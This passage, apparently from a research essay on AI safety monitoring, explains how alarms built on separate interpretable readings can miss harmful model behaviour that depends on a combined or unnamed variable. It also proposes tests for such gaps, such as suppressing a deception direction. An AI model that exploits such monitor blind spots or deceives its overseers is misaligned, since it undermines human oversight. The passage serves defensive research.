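A combined variable creates a further problem, because several labels may each cover only part of it. Suppose a safety system has to respond when the entropy of two gases rises by more than 15 J/K, but it has only separate alarms for heating and mixing, each set to go off at 15 J/K. If the gases mix and also warm from 300 K to 476 K, each change adds 11.5 J/K, so neither alarm goes off even though the total rise is 23 J/K.

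The gap can grow with the number of labels. Suppose harmful behaviour depends on an equal combination of ten independent named readings, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

v = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀)/√10.

Each label then accounts for only 10 percent of the variation in v. If all ten readings rise to 1, an ordinary value for any one of them, v rises to about 3.2. If the readings follow a bell curve, v would get that high by chance less than one time in a thousand. An alarm triggered only by a single reading above 2 would not go off.

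A monitor that added up the ten readings would catch this case without any new concept, if someone knew which readings to add. If v also depended on something that none of the labels measured, no combination of labels could fully capture it. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a model's actions might depend on a variable that relates oversight, uncertainty, available tools and task progress in a way with no counterpart in human psychology. Their example is hypothetical, but researchers can test for such gaps.

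One test is to train two detectors of harmful actions, one on the named readings alone and the other on all the activations. If the second does clearly better on new cases, the named readings are missing information that helps predict harmful actions. Another test is to suppress the deception direction and see whether the deceptive actions stop. If they only become less frequent, other variables are probably involved.

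An alarm can also use a variable that nobody has interpreted, as long as the variable reliably predicts harmful actions. But building one requires examples of the harm, which may be rare, and the people who respond to it will find it hard to tell whether the alarm is right. They could check an alarm for deception by reading the conversation to see whether the model deceived anyone, but they won't know what to look for if the variable has no name. They also have less reason to expect that the alarm will still predict harm when the model is given a new kind of task.
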